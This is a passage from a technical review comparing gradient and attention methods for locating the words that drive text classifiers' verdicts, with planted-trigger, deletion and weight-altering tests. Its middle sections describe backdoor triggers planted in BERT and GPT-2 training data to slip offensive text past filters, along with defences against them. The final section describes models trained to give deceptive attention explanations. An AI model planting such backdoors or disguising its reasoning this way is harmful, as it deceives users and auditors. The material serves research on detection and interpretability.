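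The LSTM may have passed information from the articles to other words before the attention step, which would let the model use an article while attending to a neighbouring word. Zhou and colleagues also trained models that had to select a fixed share of the words and classify the review from those alone. When every article was informative, nearly all of these models selected almost as many articles as that share allowed, so it was possible to find the articles.

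They recommend a similar trial before relying on an explanation method. A developer would train a model that must use a known feature, then check whether the method highlights that feature. For a toxicity scorer, the developer would train a second scorer on data with planted words. The result would apply to the original scorer only if the two scorers work in similar ways.

Zhou and colleagues tested gradients only on pictures, so we can't use their text experiments to compare gradients with attention. Their attention model also has far fewer steps than a transformer.

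### Both signals on the same planted words

Security researchers have compared the two methods directly in BERT. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger in the training data to control a model's classifications later, for example to get an offensive tweet past a filter. In *IMBERT*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to find the triggers with either the L2 gradient norm or attention, and then remove them.

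The tests used film reviews, tweets labelled for offensive language, and news articles, with triggers planted in 20% of the training texts. One attack inserted one, three or five rare strings, such as "cf" and "mn". Another inserted the phrase "I watched this movie" in the film reviews and "no cross, no crown" in the other two datasets. Each method selected as many tokens as the trigger contained, and the table shows the percentage of those tokens that belonged to the trigger.

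| Trigger | Signal | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | Gradient norm | 98.5 | 97.5 | 94.2 |
| Rare strings | Attention | 56.7 | 60.6 | 35.5 |
| Phrase | Gradient norm | 73.1 | 59.8 | 76.2 |
| Phrase | Attention | 59.9 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

The gradient norm was far better than attention at finding rare strings. With phrases, its lead shrank, and attention did better on the tweets. The lower scores for phrases may not all reflect errors, because researchers who plant a phrase know roughly where the cause is but not which of its words the model uses. If the model recognises "no cross, no crown" from "crown" alone, a faithful method would give the other tokens low scores, but the test would count them as missed.

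The attention score here also differs from the one in LASER-EDIT. He and colleagues averaged the last layer's weights over all heads and positions, whereas LASER-EDIT takes the maximum over heads of the CLS token's weights. Averaging could hide a trigger that only one or two heads respond to, so the result is strong evidence against average attention but weaker evidence against the LASER-EDIT version.

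The gradients in texts with a trigger were small overall because the model was very confident about these texts. This fits the factor 1 − p in the energy's gradient. To protect ordinary texts, He and colleagues therefore deleted a high-ranking token only if its gradient norm was below 1.

Even with a good ranking, a program must decide how many words to select. With a fixed limit of three tokens, the rare-string attack still worked on 60.4% of film reviews after the gradient-based deletions. When the program was given the number of planted tokens, the figure fell to 12.2%. He and colleagues think the fixed limit makes the program delete words that the correct verdict depends on. LASER-EDIT's above-average rule has the same problem, since it must set the number of words without information about how many are responsible.

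Attention responds to planted words in some transformers. In an example from *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), a BERT model attended mainly to "brilliant" in a clean sentence. Adding the trigger "entirely" shifted both the attention and a separate importance score to that word.

### Planted names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a subtler cause in GPT-2, a language model that reads text from left to right. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names, adding the name from the negative reviews to positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%, so the name had a strong influence, but the rest of the review still mattered.

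They then asked whether a method's scores could separate the planted name from a random name in the same review. Integrated gradients did this less well than LIME and a new method based on attention. The new method selects the heads that most affect the choice between the two labels. For each token, it multiplies the head's attention weight by the effect on the label of the information the head takes from that token:

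token score = Σ α_t r_t, over the selected heads

This is the contribution αr from the one-layer classifier, calculated for heads in a deeper model. One head in the last layer gave more attention to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured the matching label more strongly.

The experiment supports using attention together with the information it carries. It did not rank words by raw attention or by gradient norm, so it doesn't show which of those would find the names. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that their method could highlight a full stop if the model has already gathered the sentence's meaning there.

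### From planted words to real violations

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, tests with planted causes are especially useful for language because many misleading cues are particular words or fixed patterns, which researchers can insert and verify. Planted shortcuts also resemble some real faults in scorers. For example, a toxicity scorer that reacts to any mention of a group name has learned a rule much like the single-word shortcut. The results are good evidence for using the gradient norm to audit a BERT-type scorer for such a rule.

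Unlike the words in insults and contradictions, the symbols that Bastings and colleagues added were new to the model, so it learned their embeddings only from the altered training data. Methods that multiply by the embedding may work differently on familiar words. An ordinary word also rarely determines the verdict by itself. "Sick" may be an insult, a compliment or a medical fact, and a scorer must use the rest of the sentence to distinguish these.

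There is some evidence that the gradient norm's advantage extends to familiar words. When He and colleagues deleted the three highest-scoring tokens from film reviews without triggers, accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points with the gradient norm and by 8.3 with attention. The gradient norm apparently ranked more of the words the classification depended on, such as "tedious", highly enough to be deleted.

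If a text contains several words that would each be enough for a violation, saturation could reduce their gradients to zero, as in the earlier example with two insults. The gradient norm still found rare strings, although many texts contained three or five of them and the model had learned to respond to one. The problem may therefore be less common in BERT than the simple example suggests.

Another method did have trouble when a text had more than one planted cause. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) located triggers by passing the classification score back through BERT and dividing it among the tokens. On offensive tweets, their defence reduced the attack's success rate by 61 percentage points when each text had one planted word, but by only 24 points when it had three. With three words, each may have received too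 little of the score to stand out. But the method worked with several triggers in other datasets, so they think the main problem is that rare tokens get unreliable scores.

Sometimes several words cause a contradiction together. Suppose the premise is "Maria owns a cat or a dog, but not both" and the hypothesis is "Maria owns a cat and a dog". Owning either animal alone is compatible with the premise, but owning both contradicts it. Changing "cat" to "car" would remove the contradiction, as would changing "dog" to "boat" or "and" to "or". High scores for all three words would help an editor, but they wouldn't show that changing one of them is enough.

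The two-token rules are the planted tests closest to the example about Maria. With BERT, the gradient norm found both tokens in nearly every text, which suggests that it can find words that act together. But the planted tokens are the same in every text, so a model can memorise them. In the example about Maria, "cat" and "dog" matter only because of the premise, and the scorer has to work out what "not both" rules out.

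He and colleagues also planted triggers in two tasks that require comparing texts, one on questions and possible answers and one on paraphrases. Their triggers determined the label without any comparison, so these experiments don't reproduce the difficulty of detecting a contradiction. A closer test would plant one token in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and make the label depend on whether they match. None of these studies did that, so they can't explain why attention missed most of the contradictory words that people had marked.

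## Tests that delete or replace words

A deletion test can check a localisation method on any existing scorer and any text, whereas a planted-word test needs a scorer trained for the purpose. The tester deletes the tokens with the highest token scores, or replaces them with a placeholder, and runs the scorer again. If the verdict depended on those tokens, the scorer should become less confident in it. Nobody has to mark spans or know in advance which words matter.

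### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flips

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined two measures that later studies have adopted. Let p(x) be the probability that the scorer gives its original verdict on text x, r the selected tokens, and x∖r the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because the verdict weakens without the selected tokens. A low sufficiency score is good because the selected tokens alone support the verdict almost as well as the whole text. Both scores depend on how many tokens the tester selects, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

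The fraction of tokens needed to flip a decision is

f = k/n

where n is the number of tokens in the text and k is the smallest number of top-ranked tokens whose deletion changes the verdict. A lower fraction is better. A simpler version deletes only the top token and counts how many texts get a new verdict.

Suppose a scorer gives "The waiter was an idiot today" a toxic probability of 0.90. Method A ranks "idiot" first, while method B ranks "waiter" first, "today" second and "idiot" third. With invented probabilities, and deleting or keeping only the top word for the first two measures, the results are:

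| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic probability without the top word | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Toxic probability of the top word alone | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Fraction of tokens to flip the verdict | 1/6 | 3/6 |

The last row assumes that the verdict flips when the probability falls below 0.5, which happens only once "idiot" is gone. An editor may need a larger drop. LASER-EDIT allows a toxic probability of at most 0.05, so the text would still fail at 0.20.

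### Where gradients beat attention

DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention in classifiers that pass BERT's output through an LSTM and then a single attention layer. The table shows the five datasets on which they used BERT. The random columns use random numbers as token scores.

| Task | Comp., attention | Comp., gradient | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., gradient | Suff., random |
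|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.487 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.224 |

Gradients had higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets. Attention had better sufficiency on five, but never by more than 0.015, whereas gradients led by 0.111 on inference. On that task, the tokens with the most attention supported the verdict less well than randomly chosen tokens.

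Of these tasks, inference most resembles detecting contradictions, and film reviews are probably the closest to toxicity. Gradients were clearly better on inference, while the two signals were close on film reviews. Son and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the signals with human marks, which makes it less likely that attention did poorly on contradictions only because of how people marked them. However, the attention layer in these tests differs from the CLS attention in LASER-EDIT, and it reads vectors that the LSTM has already mixed.

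LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients on six of the seven datasets, reaching 0.437 on inference. But LIME gets its scores by deleting words, so this test measures almost exactly what LIME estimates.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did not test attention, but their study shows how much the choice of gradient method matters. They masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and plotted the classifier's performance at each step. The area under this curve is small if performance collapses early, so a lower number is better. The results for BERT are averages over five training runs:

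| Method | Inference (e-SNLI) | Film reviews | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, averaged over dimensions | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The gradient norm did far better than random scores on the two datasets with short texts. Gradient times input did about as well when the researchers took the length of the product vector, as ToxiTrace does, but no better than random when they averaged the vector's signed values. The researchers suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens.

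For BERT, no method did meaningfully better than random scores on film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens. For an LSTM, the gradient norm beat random scores on the same reviews, by 36.2 to 49.3, so it can work on long texts.

### Where the order changes

Attention does better in some later studies of transformers. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, used the CLS token's attention in the last layer, averaged over heads, which is close to the signal in LASER-EDIT. They measured the fraction of tokens needed to flip the verdict in BERT and two related models:

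| Method | Film sentences | News topics | Medical trials | Reading comprehension | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Random scores | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

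Deleting words in order of attention weight changed the prediction after fewer deletions than using gradient times input on four datasets, and the two methods tied on the fifth. Even with attention, the prediction changed only after more than half of an average sentence in the film data was deleted.

The type of network seems to matter a great deal. The same two researchers put an attention layer on five kinds of encoder in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). The table gives the fraction of tokens needed for a flip, averaged over five datasets and two forms of attention. An MLP processes each word separately, and a CNN processes short runs of neighbouring words.

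| Encoder | Attention | Attention times gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Gradient times input beat attention in every encoder except BERT. Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal. In their models with a single attention mechanism, comprehensiveness was higher for gradient times input (0.310) than for attention (0.248). In their transformers, which answered questions about pictures, it was higher for attention (0.136) than for gradient times input (0.090).

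These results don't show that attention beats the gradient norm, because the studies that favour attention compared it with gradient times input and integrated gradients, not with the norm. In BERT, Atanasova and colleagues found gradient times input useless when they averaged its signed values, while the norm of the plain gradient worked well. In *Enjoy the Salience*, gradient times input was barely better than random scores on film sentences and slightly worse on tweets, so it was a weak baseline for attention. The reversal is a good reason to prefer attention to signed gradient times input in a BERT-type scorer, but it doesn't settle the choice between attention and the gradient norm in LASER-EDIT.

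Extra training can improve attention's results on these tests. *Enjoy the Salience* added a penalty that pulls the CLS token's attention towards words picked out by a keyword-extraction algorithm. The fraction needed for a flip fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on reading comprehension and from 0.25 to 0.14 on medical trials, but rose from 0.43 to 0.53 on news. The second study multiplied each word's attention by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. For BERT, this cut the fraction for attention times gradient from 0.52 to 0.29. Both methods produce a new scorer, as ToxiTrace does. They aim to reduce the mixing of information between positions, so the results support the explanation that this mixing helps make attention unreliable.

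### Checking the direction

The faithfulness violation test by Liu and colleagues checks whether a token's score has the right sign. It takes the token x* whose score w* is largest in absolute value, removes it, and computes the change in confidence:

ΔC = p(x) − p(x∖x*)

The method's result counts as a violation if w* and ΔC have opposite signs. Suppose a scorer gives a comment containing "lovable idiot" a toxic probability of 0.7, and "lovable" has the largest attention weight, 0.4. If deleting "lovable" raises the probability to 0.9, ΔC is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The weight is positive, so this is a violation, and an editor who deleted the word would have made the comment worse.

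The table shows how often each method committed a violation:

| Method | Models with one attention mechanism | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention times gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |

In the transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores. Gradient times input was slightly worse, so a signed score doesn't help if the sign is often wrong. A version of attention times gradient that combines all the layers had the lowest violation rate, 21.2%. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth causes some of the errors, and violations did become more common when they added non-linear layers to the simpler models.

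They did not test the gradient norm. It is never negative, so a violation occurs whenever the token with the largest norm counts against the verdict. In one of their experiments, on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by the gradient reduced this to 2%, while multiplying it by the gradient's absolute value reduced it to 15%. Gradient size may therefore favour words that support the verdict, although this gradient was taken with respect to the attention weights and not the embeddings.

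Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these errors. Liu and colleagues found that each measure had nearly the same value for texts with a violation as for texts without one, probably because these measures remove many tokens at once and one wrong token has little effect. The violation test has the opposite weakness, since it uses only one token per text. It also counts a change in confidence of 0.001 in the wrong direction as much as a change of 0.5.

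### Texts with holes

The main objection to all these tests is that deletion produces text unlike the scorer's training data. A scorer trained on whole sentences has to judge "The waiter was an today". If its confidence falls, the cause may be the missing insult or the broken sentence. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, add that a scorer probably doesn't process the damaged text as it did the original, so its new output may reveal little about the original verdict. This objection applies even more to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, because sufficiency often leaves only a few disconnected words.

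Deleting random tokens gives a rough estimate of how much deletion itself lowers the scorer's confidence, whichever words are removed. In the ERASER inference task, random deletion lowered confidence by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.105 for deleting the tokens with the most attention. Most of attention's apparent effect could therefore come from deleting any tokens at all. But some of the random deletions will have removed important words, so the 0.081 also includes the effect of losing those words.

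Comparing two methods at the same number of deletions removes only part of the problem, because some deletions may damage the text more than others. Attention weights are often highest on full stops and commas, and a sentence without its full stop is still close to normal text. Deleting a verb leaves a much stranger sentence, so a method that selects verbs may score better because of that damage.

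### Retraining and training with masks

A tester can retrain the scorer so that its training data includes damaged text. DeYoung and colleagues point to ROAR, a method by Hooker and colleagues that removes the top-ranked parts of every input and trains a new model for each fraction removed. If the new model does badly even though it was trained on such inputs, the removed parts must have carried information about the label.

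Retraining the scorer on masked text answers the objection about unfamiliar text, but it no longer tests which words the original scorer relied on. If a method ranks "idiot" highly and the tester masks it everywhere, the new scorer can learn to rely on "liar" instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even though the original scorer depended on "idiot". The tester could mask a few words at a time, retrain, and compute new token scores before masking more, so that "liar" is masked in a later round. The new scorer may also learn from the position of the masks, since a gap after "you are an" suggests an insult.

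In a related experiment in *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras kept only the 20% of tokens with the most attention and trained a new classifier on them. Its F1 on news topics was 0.92, against 0.93 for a classifier trained on the full text. The gap was also small for reading comprehension (0.75 and 0.76), but larger for film sentences (0.83 and 0.91). They think some tasks need only a small part of the text. In such tasks, many different selections could pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence that the original scorer used the selected words.

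Retraining is also slow. Testing two signals at ten levels of deletion requires training 20 new scorers. At the training times Son and colleagues reported, that would take about 80 hours for toxicity and 30 days for contradiction on one graphics card.

Training a single scorer to accept masks from the start, by hiding random words in its training texts, takes less computation than retraining. The tester can then compute token scores and run the deletion test on the same scorer. BERT saw mask tokens in its initial training, but the later training that turns it into a classifier normally uses whole texts. For constraints, the main difficulty is that masking a word can make the text's label wrong. If the program masks "idiot" in a toxic comment but keeps the label "toxic", the scorer learns that a mask can be toxic. Its score may then stay high when the tester masks an insult, which would make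 a good localisation method look bad. Like retraining, this approach does not help an auditor whose scorer was trained without masks.

### Masking in proportion to importance

Zhao and Aletras keep the scorer unchanged but, instead of removing whole tokens, set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If a token has a score a between 0 and 1, each number in its embedding is kept with probability 1 − a in the comprehensiveness test and with probability a in the sufficiency test. For example, if "idiot" has a score of 0.75 and its embedding has 768 numbers, the comprehensiveness test sets about 576 of them to zero. For a token with a score of 0.1, it sets about 77 to zero.

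They then divide the fall in confidence by the fall that results from zeroing the whole input:

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) / (p(x) − p(0))

where x′ is the partly masked text and 0 the fully zeroed one. The formula assumes that zeroing everything lowers the confidence. Every token takes part, so the tester doesn't have to choose how many to delete.

Zhao and Aletras checked whether the soft tests are better than the ordinary ones by measuring how often each rated a real localisation method above random scores for the same text. They used four datasets and five methods, including attention and gradient times input. Ordinary comprehensiveness rated the real method higher in 39.4% of cases, and soft comprehensiveness in 52.9%. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%.

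The improvement is clear, but choosing at random would favor the real method half the time. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because the formulas turn every rise in confidence into 0, and a case where both sets of scores get 0 counts as a failure. The results also varied between datasets, with soft comprehensiveness at 64.9% on news and 40.6% on reading comprehension. The comparison also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which the results above make doubtful for gradient times input in transformers. If a method is no better than random, a good test should favor it only half the time.

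Soft masking can leave an embedding with three quarters of its numbers missing, which doesn't match any word in the scorer's vocabulary. Networks are often trained with milder damage of this kind, though, through a technique called dropout. The result also depends on the sizes of the token scores, not just their order, so two methods that rank the tokens identically can get different results. That difference doesn't matter to an editor who uses the scores only to choose spans.

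A test can also replace the selected words with others that fit. Balkır and colleagues did this to estimate necessity, and later tests on large language models do it with fluent counterfactuals. Replacement leaves no gaps in the text, but the result depends on the chosen replacement.

### Insults and contradictions under deletion

None of the deletion studies described here used a toxicity scorer, but the test suits toxicity fairly well. Deleting "stupid" from "the stupid waiter" leaves "the waiter", which is normal, inoffensive text, so the fall in the score measures how much the word contributed to the toxicity. Even when a deletion leaves ungrammatical text, such as "The waiter was an today", the result contains no insult, so a good scorer should rate it as non-toxic.

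Contradictions are harder to test by deleting words. Atanasova and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI in which the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." Deleting "empty-handed" leaves a complete claim that is compatible with the premise. But if the premise is that a film was not nominated and the hypothesis is "The film was nominated", deleting "nominated" leaves "The film was", which claims nothing and so neither contradicts the premise nor agrees with it. The scorer still returns a number. If the contradiction score falls, the test counts "nominated" as responsible, which happens to be right, but deleting "film" might also make the sentence meaningless and lower the score. The test can't distinguish a word that makes the claim false from a word that the sentence needs to make any claim at all.

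Deletion also can't show that a word is missing. One repair of the nomination sentence in LASER-EDIT inserted "not", and no deletion has that effect.

A different problem arises when a text contains two insults, as in "The waiter was an idiot and a liar". As in the earlier example of saturation, deleting either insult may barely change the score, because the other one remains. A method that ranks "idiot" first would then score poorly on a test that removes only the top word. In the study of five encoders, deleting the token with the most attention changed only 4.8% of BERT's verdicts. Redundant words may partly explain that low figure, along with poor rankings.

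Deleting words cumulatively flips the verdict quickly if the method ranks both insults near the top. A method that ranks them first and second flips it after 2 of the 8 words are deleted, while one that ranks "idiot" first and "liar" last needs all 8 deleted, although both methods rank an insult first. Sufficiency is a fairer test of the second method, because "idiot" alone is enough to make the text toxic. For an editor, however, the second method's ranking is worse, because the comment will not pass until both insults are gone.

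## Tests that alter the model

A deletion test changes the text, but a tester can also keep the text and change the numbers inside the scorer. It is hard to claim that attention weights explain a verdict if very different weights give the same verdict, or if the verdict changes while the weights stay the same. Researchers first ran such experiments on attention, in a dispute that began in 2019, and then on gradients.

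### Different weights, same verdict

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they expected of a faithful explanation: attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of their models encode the text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over it in both directions, and combine the resulting vectors in a single attention layer.

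To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradients and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Two rankings agree on a pair of words if both put the same word higher. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%. The table gives the average τ for the BiLSTM and for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Ranges cover the different classes.

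| Task | BiLSTM | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Jain and Wallace compute their gradient score as the absolute value of gradient times input, with the attention weights held fixed, so these figures don't describe the gradient norm directly. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is wrong, and they don't treat gradients as the truth. They add that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ. Localisation uses only the top few words of a ranking, and they note that the two rankings could still agree on those.

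For the second property, they searched each text for the set of attention weights that differed most from the original while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, they found sets whose divergence from the original was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights at random changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

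An invented example shows why the encoder matters. As before, r is the logit the classifier would produce if one token had all the weight. The original weights for "waiter", "idiot" and "today" are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the new ones are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Encoder | r for waiter, idiot, today | Logit, original weights | Logit, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 0, 2.6, 0 | 2.08 | 0.26 |
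| Recurrent | 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.08 | 2.01 |

The recurrent encoder has already spread the insult to every position, so it hardly matters which position gets the weight.

Texts labelled as showing diabetes were an exception, because changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis. The same may be true of a comment with one obvious insult. Jain and Wallace still concluded that standard attention modules don't explain predictions in any meaningful way, and that researchers should stop presenting them as explanations.

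### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether attention weights reflect the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words contributed to those vectors. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some applied attention to words, and others combined words into sentences and then applied attention to the sentences.

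Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision of the recurrent models with sentence attention, even though these models typically weighted ten sentences or fewer. Several sentences may each contain enough evidence for the decision.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of the two often did slightly better still. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They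 concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

These gradients have a sign and are taken with respect to the attention weights, whereas the gradient norm is computed from gradients with respect to the embeddings. So the result is better evidence for attention times gradient than for the gradient norm.

### Weights are not free parameters

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with its other layers, and the search replaces those weights without showing that any model would produce the new ones. The search also has great freedom, since an average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which gives it 179 weights to adjust while keeping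 a single output number in place. Even if other weights also explain the output, the original weights can still be a good explanation.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) first tested whether the models needed attention by training LSTMs whose attention weights were always equal. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01 compared with learned attention. The paper excluded both datasets from its later tests because attention can't be expected to explain a model's predictions on a task that doesn't need it.

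Next, they trained whole alternative models to give nearly the same outputs as the original LSTM but very different attention weights. They also gave each LSTM's attention weights to a simple model that processes words separately, to see whether the weights were higher for informative words. The table gives F1 scores for a strong version of the alternative models, whose attention weights diverged from the originals by 0.58 to 0.65 on average.

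| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Alternative LSTM | Its own | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
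| Word by word | From the alternative LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that contain information about which words matter. On three of the four datasets, the alternative weights helped the simple model much less than the ordinary LSTM's weights did.

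But the results for film reviews also support Jain and Wallace. The alternative LSTM classified reviews as accurately as the original, although its attention weights were a worse guide to informative words than equal weights. A user who saw only its accuracy would have no reason to distrust its attention. The word-by-word test also measures whether the weights are useful to another model, which doesn't establish that the LSTM itself relied on the words with high weights.

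Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting values. Across these models, attention stayed much the same on film sentences but varied widely on records without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those records means little.

They conclude that the answer depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Alternative models exist for some tasks, which should make researchers hesitate to read attention as the only true account of a decision, but this doesn't invalidate work that uses attention to give plausible reasons.

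*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises the design of the alternative models. Training a model to repeat the original's mistakes limits the search because it pushes the model towards the same patterns in the data. Very different weights may also reflect another valid reason, unless the tester knows which explanations are plausible for the text. If a comment contains both "idiot" and "liar", one scorer may attend to the first insult and another to the second without either being misleading.

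### What carries over to transformers

Most of these experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer. A BERT-type scorer has attention in every layer, so the correlations and flip rates can't be applied to it directly. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-headed attention may behave differently.

The likely cause does carry over to transformers, because they too mix information between positions. Their residual connections also preserve what the CLS token collected in earlier layers, whatever its attention weights are in the layer the user examines. Changing the weights in that one layer might matter even less than in an LSTM, though none of the three studies tested this.

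Attention weights may be harder to alter in tasks that compare two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train alternative models with different attention weights for question answering and inference. This is weak evidence, because a better search might succeed. Stable weights may also fall on the wrong words. On contradictory sentences, the attention weights picked out only about a third of the words that people had marked.

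Attention can also stay nearly the same while the outcome changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The average weights did not indicate whether the model would obey, though averaging over heads and layers may hide a head whose weights did differ.

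### Hiding words from attention

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) objected that weights that a model never produces would not mislead anyone. They therefore trained models to produce misleading weights. The training penalized a model for giving attention to words on a list, such as "he" and "she", but the model could still use those words for its predictions.

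One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. Another was to identify a person's gender, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. The table gives BERT's results. Attention is the largest share of its CLS weights that any head gave to the listed words.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with hidden words | Ordinary attention | Attention with hidden words |
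|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 99.7% | below 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | below 0.001% |

The gender model must still have used the pronouns, because it could not have exceeded about 73% without them. The measure is also similar to the attention score in LASER-EDIT. However, the BERT model that Pruthi and colleagues used was not an ordinary scorer, because they restricted its flow of information so that listed and unlisted words could not mix.

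The researchers found two ways in which their simpler models kept using the listed words despite the penalty. The recurrent model passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, it still identified the gender correctly in over 99% of the biographies. A model without an encoder couldn't pass information between words, so it gave the listed words much longer vectors, which made up for their tiny weights. Multiplying weights by vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, might reveal the longer vectors but wouldn't reveal information that had moved to other words.

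Hiding the words sometimes reduced accuracy. On film sentences with an unrelated sentence added, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, but BERT's stayed above 90%.

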